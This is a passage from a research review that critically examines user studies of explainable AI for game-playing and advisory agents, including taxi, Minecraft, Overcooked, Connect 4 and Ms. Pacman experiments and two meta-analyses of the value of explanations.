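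The paired effect size also can't be compared directly with the standardised mean differences elsewhere in this report, which divide by the spread of individual scores. Calculated that way, the effect on reward is about 0.50. Paired effect sizes are often larger because people who do well in one condition tend to do well in the other, so their differences between conditions vary less than their scores.

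The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.08 between a player's two rewards here, so a player's score with one explanation barely predicted their score with the other. For decision time, the implied correlation is about 0.42. Twelve steps may be too few for skill to outweigh luck. Practice could also have lowered the correlation between rewards by raising everyone's second score, since half the players had ADESSE second and half had LIME second.

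Longer trials might therefore help as much as more players. A full shift in the taxi environment has 54 steps, and averaging over more of them would reduce the effect of luck. If the two rewards had a correlation of 0.5, a study would need only about 34 people to detect the same 8-point difference.

### What was ADESSE compared with?

Even with 70 players, a study with the same two conditions could not show whether explaining the advice helps. If players given advice alone would have averaged 85 points, then both explanations helped, and ADESSE helped more. But if they would have averaged 98, ADESSE added nothing and the LIME maps lowered scores, perhaps by distracting people. The published results fit both possibilities, and only a condition with advice but no explanation could distinguish between them.

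The choice of baseline makes the second story easier to believe. When Schleibaum and colleagues introduced the five LIME saliency maps per step, they said they expected them to be overwhelming. Comparing ADESSE with LIME is reasonable because LIME is popular, but beating a version expected to overwhelm people is a weak test (a common problem in these studies, as described earlier). A fairer comparison would have used a single LIME map showing only the most influential input.

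ADESSE also gave players more help with the game itself. Its heatmap shows where the adviser predicts passengers will be and how many taxis will compete for them, which helps even players who ignore the advice. The LIME maps show which parts of the input influenced the advice, and a cell can be influential because it is worth avoiding.

The arrows reveal more of the adviser's policy, because they recommend a move from each of the 400 cells, while plain advice recommends one only from the current cell. A player who wants to try a different cell can see in advance where the adviser would go from there, although the demand may have changed by the next step. So if players did earn more with ADESSE, they may have benefited from getting more advice rather than from understanding the reasons for it.

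The arrows would also reveal the answer in a forward-simulation test, so researchers would have to hide them or ask about a new situation.

It is also unclear which part of ADESSE made the difference, since players always saw the list, the heatmap and the arrows together. The arrows alone could have produced the whole effect, or the list of inputs could have slowed players down without improving their choices. An experiment comparing advice alone, advice with arrows, and advice with the full display would separate some of these effects, but it would need more people.

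### How often did players follow the advice?

One aim of the study was to find out how explanations affect whether people follow the advice. The software recorded the percentage of steps on which each player followed it, and a questionnaire asked players how much they had followed it and how confident they were that their own choices were better. *ADESSE* reports none of these results in its main text or appendix. The answer should be in the game logs, which accompany the paper as a data file.

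Those percentages would affect how to interpret the other results, because the difference in decision time has two possible explanations. Players may have saved time by accepting the advice without much thought, if they followed it much more often with ADESSE. If they followed it less often and still earned at least as much, the heatmap may have helped them find good moves of their own.

Players may not have needed to follow every recommendation. In tests without people, the adviser averaged 6.85 points per step, or about 82 over twelve steps, while players averaged 98 with ADESSE and 90 with LIME. This is only a rough comparison, because the adviser's tests may have used different starting points and longer shifts. Running the adviser alone from the players' starting positions would show what they would have earned by always following it. This would require no new participants.

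## Do people play better with an agent that explains itself?

Explanations don't always help people play better. In a Minecraft experiment, a short line about what an AI teammate was doing helped the slower players, but explanations held the faster ones back. Players of a hectic cooking game scored no better with explanations than without. The clearest gains came when people studied explanations first and then played without them.

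### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to build an 89-piece house in the video game Minecraft as quickly as possible, with help from an AI-controlled robot. The robot gathered materials, crafted some parts and left them in a shared chest, but only the human could build.

The robot followed small decision trees that the researchers had written by hand. Participants first built the house alone. They then built it three times with the robot, in random order:

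- with no explanation
- with a status line that named the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- with the robot's decision tree on screen and the branch in use highlighted

Players could always see the game from the robot's point of view as well as their own. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the program was the same each time.

In a separate experiment to test whether the explanations were informative, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation improved their answers about how the robot made decisions, and the tree also improved their predictions of what the robot would do.

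But understanding the robot better did not always make people faster. Paleja and colleagues saw two clusters in the times participants had taken to build the house alone, and called the 13 slower people novices and the 17 faster ones experts. Novices finished significantly sooner with the status line than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without (*t* = 2.09, which gives a p-value of about 0.04). Paleja and colleagues plot the differences in build time but do not print the averages, and the tests show only that the differences are unlikely to be chance, not how many minutes they amounted to.

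Even the "novices" had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. The researchers split participants into novices and experts after seeing the build times, and a different dividing line might have changed the results. The test for experts seems to combine the two kinds of explanation, so the tree may have caused most of their delay and the status line little of it.

Another result supports the idea that experts had too much to look at. Half the participants also saw how the robot worked out what the human was doing. Experts who got this extra information were significantly slower than experts who saw only how the robot chose its own actions.

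Taken together, novices and experts rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although the tree did not make either group faster.

### A cooking game with spoken explanations

In the game Overcooked, two players share a cramped kitchen and raise a joint score by cooking and delivering soups. Researchers often use a version of it to study teamwork between people and AI. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used it to test explanations from an agent that had learned its policy, in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*.

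At every step of the game, one part of the agent picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part works out the movements. The explanations describe the current subtask. In a pilot with eight students, constant messages were overwhelming, so the final version sent one only at certain moments, such as when the human was in the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks. Messages were at least six seconds apart.

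The researchers randomly assigned participants to play without explanations, with explanations as text at the bottom of the screen, or with the same words spoken by a synthetic voice. Everyone played four rounds of 80 seconds. The analysis covers 38 people.

| | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Points gained per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
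| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Taken together, the two groups with explanations averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the group without them. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.86 standard deviations or larger, or about 18 points. For a two-sided test, the threshold would be nearer 20 points.

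The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4 points, or 3%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large gain, at least for players like these over four short rounds, but it can't distinguish a serious loss from no effect.

Players with explanations improved by 9.3 points per round, compared with 4.6 for players without them, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent.

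The groups with explanations improved faster, but they seem to have started lower and not quite caught up by the end. The reported scores appear to be averages over all four rounds. If they are, straight lines through them put the groups with explanations at about 100 points in the first round and 128 in the last, and the group without explanations at about 118 and 132. The messages may have distracted people until they learned to cope with them, or the groups may have differed by chance from the start. More rounds would show whether the players with explanations eventually pull ahead.

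The clearest result was that people felt a significantly weaker bond with the agent when it gave audio explanations than when it gave text explanations or none. The overall difference between the groups (p = 0.003) stayed significant after correcting for the 13 ratings tested.

Fernandes and Sardinha think players hear a spoken message as a promise. The agent chooses its subtask again at every step, so it could announce that it was fetching a plate and then do something else. One player in the text group noticed such contradictions, but text was easy to miss, and another player did not see the messages until the last round. The contradictions would have been harder to ignore if the messages had been spoken.

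The voice itself is another possible cause. It came from each participant's browser, so its quality varied, and an unpleasant voice could have weakened the bond. The audio group had only ten people, so the result needs repeating with a better voice and an agent that sticks to its plans.

### Seeing the agent's plan between rounds, or its next moves during play

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people look at an agent's decision tree between rounds of Overcooked instead of during play. They randomly assigned 50 people to five groups of ten, and everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Two groups had the same agent, but only one could see its tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores, though the final trees were tiny, with only two or three possible outcomes.

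A third group could edit the tree, for example by changing what the agent did when a pot was full. In the kitchen where players could choose whether to cooperate, this group did better than the group that could only look at the tree. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients, editing did not help significantly.

The agent's skill mattered more than the view of its tree. In both kitchens, the group that played with a neural network nobody could read scored significantly higher than the group that could see the tree. In simulations of the kitchen with optional cooperation, the network had averaged 295 points and the readable agent 171. A team can therefore lose more points by choosing a readable agent than it gains from understanding it.

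One way around this is to leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to predict its moves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for two kinds of Overcooked agent in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained the model on records of an agent's past games and showed players the agent's predicted next moves as arrows on the kitchen floor. They report that teams performed better with the arrows and that players were more aware of what the agent was doing.

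Unlike Fernandes and Sardinha's messages, these arrows appear where the player is already looking and show which way the agent will probably go. A message like "I'm getting an onion" doesn't show the agent's route, which is immediately useful to know in Overcooked because two players who try to enter the same square both fail to move.

### Learning from an expert and then playing alone

In the studies so far, the agent was a teammate. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) instead used an AI player as a teacher. It tested explanations in Connect 4, where players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row, and in Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently.

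All participants were beginners. They played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play, and then played three more scored games without explanations. The expert was a trained AI agent, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Seventy-five people played Connect 4 and 105 played Lunar Lander, with 15 in each condition.

The score for a game was the average reward per move:

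score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first move and *n* is the number of moves. In Connect 4, a winning move earned 10 points, blocking an opponent's win earned 5, and making an open three-in-a-row or playing in the centre earned 1. A player who made ten moves, including two in the centre, one block and a win, would score (1 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 10 = 1.7. The table shows how much the average score changed from the first three scored games to the last three.

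| What people saw while watching the expert | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The name of each action | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action and how its value compared with the alternatives | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Reasons chosen by the researchers' model | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Reasons assigned by expert rules | +0.26 | – |
| The model's reasons, less urgent ones removed | – | +0.03 |
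| The model's reasons, repeated steps grouped | – | +0.10 |
| The model's reasons, shortened in both ways | – | +0.16 |

A typical reason in Connect 4 was that column 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". People who saw the model's reasons improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, only the action, or the values. Their advantage over the group without explanations was about 0.25 points per move (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.41).

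In Lunar Lander, giving the full reasons did not help. They could list four benefits for a single engine burst, and many were the same from one moment to the next. Another version kept only the most urgent reasons and combined repeated steps, for example by telling players to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. People played better with this version than with the full reasons or any of the three simpler conditions.

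The Connect 4 result is less impressive than it looks because the score gives points for the centre, blocks and rows of three, which are the same things the agent mentions in its reasons. Someone who learned only to play in the centre more often would score higher without necessarily winning more games. Win rates against the same opponent would be a better test.

Participants were poor judges of their own progress. In every condition, including the one without explanations, most believed that watching the expert had improved their play. Das and colleagues see this as an example of beginners overestimating their ability.

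### Why learning between games differs from help during play

Someone who gets a hint before every chess move may win that game without becoming a better player. A lesson could take up time now but help in later games. A study that measures only immediate performance or only learning can miss the other effect.

Explanations shown during play take attention away from the game, so they have to be useful enough to justify it. In Minecraft, the clock kept running while people read the decision tree, and in Overcooked, the agent kept moving. In *State2Explanation*, people saw explanations while stepping through the expert's moves, but no longer had them when their own moves counted. The Alien Zoo similarly showed its counterfactuals between choices. The taxi game waited for players, so they could study the map before each move.

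People also learned different things in the two games. A Connect 4 player can use the advice to block three in a row against any opponent, without the AI, whereas knowing that the Minecraft robot is chopping birch is useful only while the robot is there. The gains in *State2Explanation* therefore show that an AI's explanations can teach people a game, but not that people understood the agent or would have worked better with it as a teammate.

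### Narrowing the choices instead of explaining them

An AI system can also help without giving reasons. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. The AI rates every burning tile, and the player can choose only from the best-rated ones.

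A single setting, ε, controls how many tiles remain. The ratings run from 0 to 1, and the player can choose any tile rated within ε of the best. If four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0 and ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. The real system adds a little randomness. People play without help when ε is 1, and the AI in effect makes the decision when it is 0.

In the study, 1,600 participants played a total of 16,000 games. At the best setting, around 0.1, their reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI's own. Each tile that catches fire takes a point off the reward, so the 29.65% improvement means roughly 30% less forest lost.

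Most of that gain came from the AI's skill, since the two percentages imply that the AI alone did about 28% better than people alone. Even the small improvement that people added is unusual, because people with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, as in the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals. The 2.31% may be slightly too high, since Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the best. However, the advantage over the AI was also significant when they combined the games from a small range of settings around the best one.

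Narrowing the choices spares people from deciding when to trust the AI, which explanations are supposed to help with, but it also stops them from overruling it. If the AI wrongly excludes the best tile, even a player who notices cannot choose it. This would be harder to accept in a hospital than in a game.

The study did not test explanations, so it cannot show that narrowing the choices works better than explaining. Its sample was more than 40 times the size of Fernandes and Sardinha's, so it was also far more likely to detect a small gain. A direct comparison would give one group the narrowed choices, another the AI's top recommendation, and a third the recommendation with an explanation.

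### What could account for the mixed results?

Explanations may slow people down because they compete with the task for attention. This would explain why Minecraft experts did worse with more information and why some Overcooked players missed the text. However, neither study found a significant difference in how demanding people found the task. Audio leaves the eyes free, but it did not lead to clearly higher scores than text. The 3-point difference has a confidence interval from about −17 to 23, so it is weak evidence either way. Questionnaires may also miss the effect of a glance that delays someone by a second, so eye tracking would be a better test.

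Expertise could explain why the same status line would help one player and be redundant for another. Experts may already expect a cooperative robot to fetch wood when wood runs low. The Overcooked result fits this idea, because Fernandes and Sardinha's participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. But their study had too few inexperienced players for a comparison, so the main evidence is still the split of 30 Minecraft players by expertise. Skill at reading explanations may matter separately from skill at the game. In the study with the editable tree, people familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in one of the two kitchens.

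Timing alone does not explain the pattern. People who saw the agent's tree between rounds of Overcooked had plenty of time to study it but scored no better. Beginners who saw reasons between games of Connect 4 did improve, but those reasons were about how to play the game, not how a teammate made decisions.

The evidence that *content* matters is stronger, because Das and colleagues randomly assigned people to different explanations and kept the timing the same. In Connect 4, giving people reasons helped but giving them values did not. Reasons also helped in Lunar Lander, but only when they were shortened. The Overcooked result fits this pattern, since the arrows gave players something they could act on at once.

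None of these studies varied when explanations appeared while keeping their content the same. A study could show one group short reasons during play and another group the same reasons between games, with beginners and experts recruited in advance for both. Each group would also need to play a final round without explanations, to measure what they had learned.

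## Can people use an explanation to tell what an agent will do and why?

People can sometimes use an explanation to tell what an agent will do and why, mostly when it contains the fact they need. They did well when a sentence named the object an agent was avoiding, or when a picture showed the room the agent had expected to find. They did no better than guessing when a heatmap showed which parts of the screen had influenced the agent's next move, and they were often confident in wrong answers.

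Participants in these experiments watch an agent rather than play, and then predict its next action, name its goal or work out why it failed.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an AI-controlled tank make 14 decisions, each time choosing which of four objects on a map to attack. The tank gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage.

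Participants first predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw only this action, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

Reward bars split the agent's expected score for each action into its sources. For example, if the agent expects 50 points from attacking a fort, the bars might show +120 for destroying it and −70 for later harm to allies.

After the last decision, each participant described how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored the descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small bonuses and deductions. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars had a significant effect when the researchers combined the two groups that saw them (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

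The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which expected penalties for attacking allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. However, some people may have earned marks by repeating what was on the screen, because one of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars display expected scores.

The predictions showed no such benefit. Accuracy varied a lot from one decision to the next, but no group improved over time. Because the explanation came after each prediction, people had to apply what they had learned to a new situation, which is harder than describing the agent in general.

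Too much information may have been part of the problem. On three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this for that reason, while one with both tried to weigh the agent's health, whether each object was a friend, and the enemies' health. People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

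### Naming Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal instead of its next action. In the game Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets her eat the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

- eating dots
- eating energy pills and ghosts
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible

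The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation, in random order. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Answers given with confidence (out of 400) | Share of those that were correct | "Helped me understand the goal" (1 to 5) |
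|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. That is a fair baseline for people without an explanation, because the researchers paired every game situation with all four goals, so people could not work out the goal from the situation alone.

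However, the study had no group that only watched the agents play. The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing, chosen for its similarity to the situation in question. A few randomly chosen clips might have worked just as well.

The video was the only format with which people did better than guessing on every goal. Their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the reward forecast, people recognised losing a life 50.5% of the time, but that was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the next-action sentence, people recognised survival 46.5% of the time, partly because they chose survival so often (144 of 400 answers). They averaged about 23% on the other goals.

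With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people most often thought it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map helps only if the features people think matter for a goal are the ones the network relies on. If the map highlights a ghost, the agent could be hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to run into it. People's accuracy of 22.5% is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to be chance, so the result is better evidence that the maps didn't help than that they made people do worse.

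### Confidence, ratings and time

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were correct, barely better than the 35% for all answers. More confident answers were generally more accurate only with the video. With the next-action sentence, people were very confident in 48 answers and got 21% of them right.

Participants' ratings of their understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, and neither did their ratings of how easy the goal was to identify. They thought the next-action sentence helped them understand the goal almost as much as the video did, but their accuracy was 24 points lower with the sentence. The reward forecast got the worst ratings but the second-best accuracy.

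The time people took to answer was a poor guide to whether they were right. Correct and incorrect answers took about equally long with three of the explanations. With the next-action sentence, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because people were imagining how the action would serve each goal. But Towers and colleagues ran four such tests, so a single p-value of 0.029 is weak evidence.

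The people who spent longest on the questions overall did tend to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.325, which in a sample of 100 has a p-value of about 0.001, although Towers and colleagues call it weak and say that slower people were not significantly more accurate. Careless participants could have caused the correlation, since anyone who clicked through at random would have been both fast and inaccurate. The survey had no attention checks to catch them, an omission the researchers say they would correct.

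### Experiments with better results

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 70 people to work out why a robot in a virtual kitchen had failed to make coffee. The researchers had trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For some people, chosen at random, each snapshot came with a picture of what the robot would have needed to find there to act correctly.

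These pictures came from a *reverse world model*, which starts from the result the user wanted and predicts the situation that should have come before it. An ordinary world model predicts what will follow an action.

Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. They were correct 65% of the time with the pictures and 27% without. The difference was significant in all four scenarios, and the pictures did not make people slower.

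This is a large effect, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. The robot had only encountered the original kitchen, so a picture of what it predicted was close to a picture of the kitchen before the change. People could find the answer by comparing that picture with the changed kitchen. A comparison group that saw an ordinary image of the original kitchen would show how much the model added. People who saw the pictures also trusted the robot more, but this is a questionable benefit because the robot had just failed four times.

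*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler task. An agent had to go up or down to reach a goal, and one kind of coloured shape on the map was dangerous to it. The 81 participants did not know which kind. The researchers chose the dangerous shape after each participant's first prediction, so that the prediction was always wrong. Participants then saw an explanation before each of two more predictions.

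One group read "experiential" explanations, for instance that the lower path passed near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. To produce these, the researchers trained an extra model for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that reward affected each position. In this group, 86% of people got both predictions right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the correct answers. The other two groups saw the agent's expected rewards, either as a heatmap (63%) or as an average for each path (67%). The experiential group's lead was statistically significant only over the group that saw no explanation.

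Participants' comments suggest why the numbers and heatmaps helped less. People who saw these explanations mostly reasoned from what the agent had done before, much like people who were given no explanation. Those who read the experiential sentences talked about the shapes and the danger.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used simulated motorway driving to test COViz, a method that shows what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. Participants had to say which of two things each agent prioritised, such as speed or changing lanes. In a study with 115 people in four separate groups, participants answered correctly 31% of the time with plain clips of the agent, 42% with COViz, 45% with reward bars and 64% with both COViz and reward bars.

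Amitai and colleagues say that COViz and the bars each did better than guessing. But if every question had two possible answers, as their example does, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only the combination of COViz and the bars would have done better than that.

In their second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation. They again gave the most correct answers with the combination, yet 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz alone first. One participant called the combination too confusing. As in the strategy game, people best understood what the agent valued when they had two explanations together, though here they could see the explanations while answering.

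The newest of these studies, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), explains an agent with a graph of causes and effects. In a battle game, for example, the graph might show that building a barracks leads to more archers, which leads to fewer heavy enemy soldiers. Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen next, each answering different questions with and without the graph. They got 8 of 8 right with it and 4 of 8 without.

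The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Players without it could look back at earlier moments in the game and see SHAP values, while players with it could not look back. The graph might therefore have helped, or the SHAP values might have distracted people. Some questions also closely suited the graph. One asked which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, which is the kind of relationship the arrows show.

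If each player answered one question per condition, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and suggestive.

| Study | What people had to work out | What the comparison group had | Correct with the best explanation | Correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Why the robot failed | Same video and snapshots | 65% | 27% |
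| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Two choices of direction | Correct answers afterwards | 86% (both right) | 55% (both right) |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | What the agent valued more | Clips of the agent | 64% | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | What would happen next | Earlier game states and SHAP values | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. But the successful explanations all gave people information directly relevant to the question. In the Ms. Pacman study, the two weakest explanations were about the agent's next action, while the question was about its long-term goal.

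The most convincing comparisons come from Singh and colleagues and from Amitai and colleagues, who showed every participant the agent's behavior but gave only some of them an explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered questions about a team of agents better with its explanations than with a baseline explanation. That comparison doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helps more than watching the team alone.

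### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

Marking a prediction right or wrong works well if the agent can only go up or down, but Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that it works badly if the agent has dozens of possible moves. They had 86 people watch an agent play noughts and crosses on 36 squares, with four in a row to win, and then predict four of its moves.

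Of the 86 people, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the last. Nearly everyone predicted the last move because it won the game. The success rate for the second and third moves was about what random guessing among the empty squares would produce. People weren't guessing at random, though, since 53 of them chose the same wrong square for the second move, and that square was among the four the agent rated highest.

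Koujalgi and colleagues therefore give partial credit based on the agent's own ratings:

loss in value = value of the agent's move − value of the predicted move

loss in rank = rank of the predicted move − 1

The value of a move is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. For the first prediction, the best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second best 0.2009, so someone who chose the second best would lose one rank and 0.0109 in value. For the second prediction, the top two values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so someone who made the same mistake would again lose one rank, but 0.0427 in value, about four times as much. Loss in value reflects how much closer the first decision was.

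Better scoring did not reveal a benefit from explanations. Eight groups of participants saw none, some or all of three charts of the agent's ratings. When predictions were marked right or wrong, the groups did not differ significantly. When they were scored by loss in rank, the only significant difference was on the first move, where people with one pair of charts did worse (p = 0.04). Over all four moves, predictions by people without explanations were off by 4.4 ranks on average, and the other groups' averages ranged from 3.9 to 5.9.

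Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored the predictions from Anderson and colleagues' strategy game and again found no significant differences, so strict marking alone probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect there.

Partial credit rewards people for choosing a move that the agent rated highly, even if their reason had nothing to do with the agent. It also requires an agent that can rate the moves it didn't make.

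### Does predicting the next move show an understanding of the agent's aim?

Researchers still test comprehension by asking people to predict an agent's next action. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, participants work out an Atari agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. This tests whether people can apply the policy to one situation, but a correct answer is weaker evidence that they know what the agent is trying to achieve.

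Agents with different goals often make the same move. If a ghost is coming from the left, a Ms. Pacman agent whose goal is to survive will go right, and so will one whose goal is to eat the dots on the right. Someone who predicts that the agent will go right may not know which goal it has. The board game is an even clearer case, since people could predict the winning move from the rules alone.

People can also understand an agent's aims without predicting its next move. In the strategy game, participants who saw both explanations described the agent better but did not predict its moves better. They may have known its aims but been unable to calculate which of four attacks would serve them best.

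Still, knowing an agent's aim probably helps people predict what it will do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two robots moved around a grid and then asked them to predict routes in new layouts. The people who predicted best had worked out from the robots' behaviour what the robots gained or lost points for. But this reasoning may not have caused their success. Narayan didn't assign participants a way of thinking, so people who were better at such puzzles may have been more likely to reason this way.

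Asking people to name the agent's goal, as Towers and colleagues did, tests long-term understanding more directly. But choosing from a list of four goals is easier than real fault-finding, where a developer may not have thought of the right answer. The answer key can also be wrong, because it is based on the reward used in training, and an agent can learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward. A participant who described such an agent accurately would be marked wrong. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, but could not tell whether this affected the results.

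Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a different standard, that people understand a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks. In one planned test case, an agent collects treasure on a grid. The researchers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 points to 1.5, and the agent may then stay near the small treasures. Someone could predict every step this agent takes and still not know that the reward is the problem.

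They have published only the design so far, but they cite an earlier experiment on finding faults. In that experiment, an agent played the game Space Invaders, and researchers had hidden its own ship's position from it. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game situations in which the agent would have acted differently.

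## How much do explanations add to AI advice on average?

Adding explanations to AI advice raises people's accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and the true figure may be close to zero. The advice itself helps people much more. These averages come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. The effect of explanations varies widely between tasks. They made no significant difference when people guessed strangers' incomes, but they made factory workers much better at sorting good circuit boards from faulty ones.

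### How a meta-analysis pools experiments

Researchers first convert every result to a common unit, here the standardised mean difference (SMD). They then average the SMDs, giving precise results more weight:

weight = 1 / variance

The variance measures how much the result would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. It is roughly 2/*n* when each of the two groups has *n* people and the effect is small.

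Suppose one experiment with 50 people per group finds an SMD of 0.50, and another with 200 per group finds 0. The variances are about 0.04 and 0.01, so the weights are 25 and 100. The average is (25 × 0.50 + 100 × 0) / 125 = 0.10.

This calculation assumes that the true effect is the same in both experiments, which is unlikely if one tested heatmaps on X-rays and the other tested rules about loans. A *random-effects model* allows the true effects to differ. It estimates their variance and adds it to each experiment's own variance. If the extra variance is 0.07, the totals become 0.11 and 0.08, the weights about 9.1 and 12.5, and the average 0.21. The small experiment now gets a larger share of the weight, because even a very large experiment covers only one setting.

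Both meta-analyses use this kind of model. They also avoid counting the same people several times when an experiment compares several explanations with one control group, by dividing that group's size by the number of comparisons.

### The two averages

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles. Haag pooled 27.

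| | 2022 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Number of comparisons with advice alone | 11 | 68 |
| People in those comparisons | 999 | 7,706 |

The averages are similar, partly because some experiments appear in both pools. Haag also reused some of the earlier team's figures where an article did not report the spread of its scores. The main advance is greater precision, as the confidence interval for the effect over advice alone is now a third as wide.

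The two teams also defined explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation. The most heavily weighted of their 11 comparisons, with 312 of the 999 people, tested whether it helped to show how certain the AI was about a dog's breed. Haag treated confidence scores as part of the plain advice, and that definition is closer to what most people mean by an explanation.

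An average near zero can include both benefits and harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, a range called the *prediction interval*. In the larger pool, about half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average barely changed (0.10). So a few settings seem to account for most of the differences, and the effect was fairly consistently small in the rest.

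### What 0.09 means in percentage points

Multiplying an SMD by the standard deviation of individual scores converts it back to points. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.6. In the 11 comparisons from 2022, the standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 12 points, which would make the gain between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

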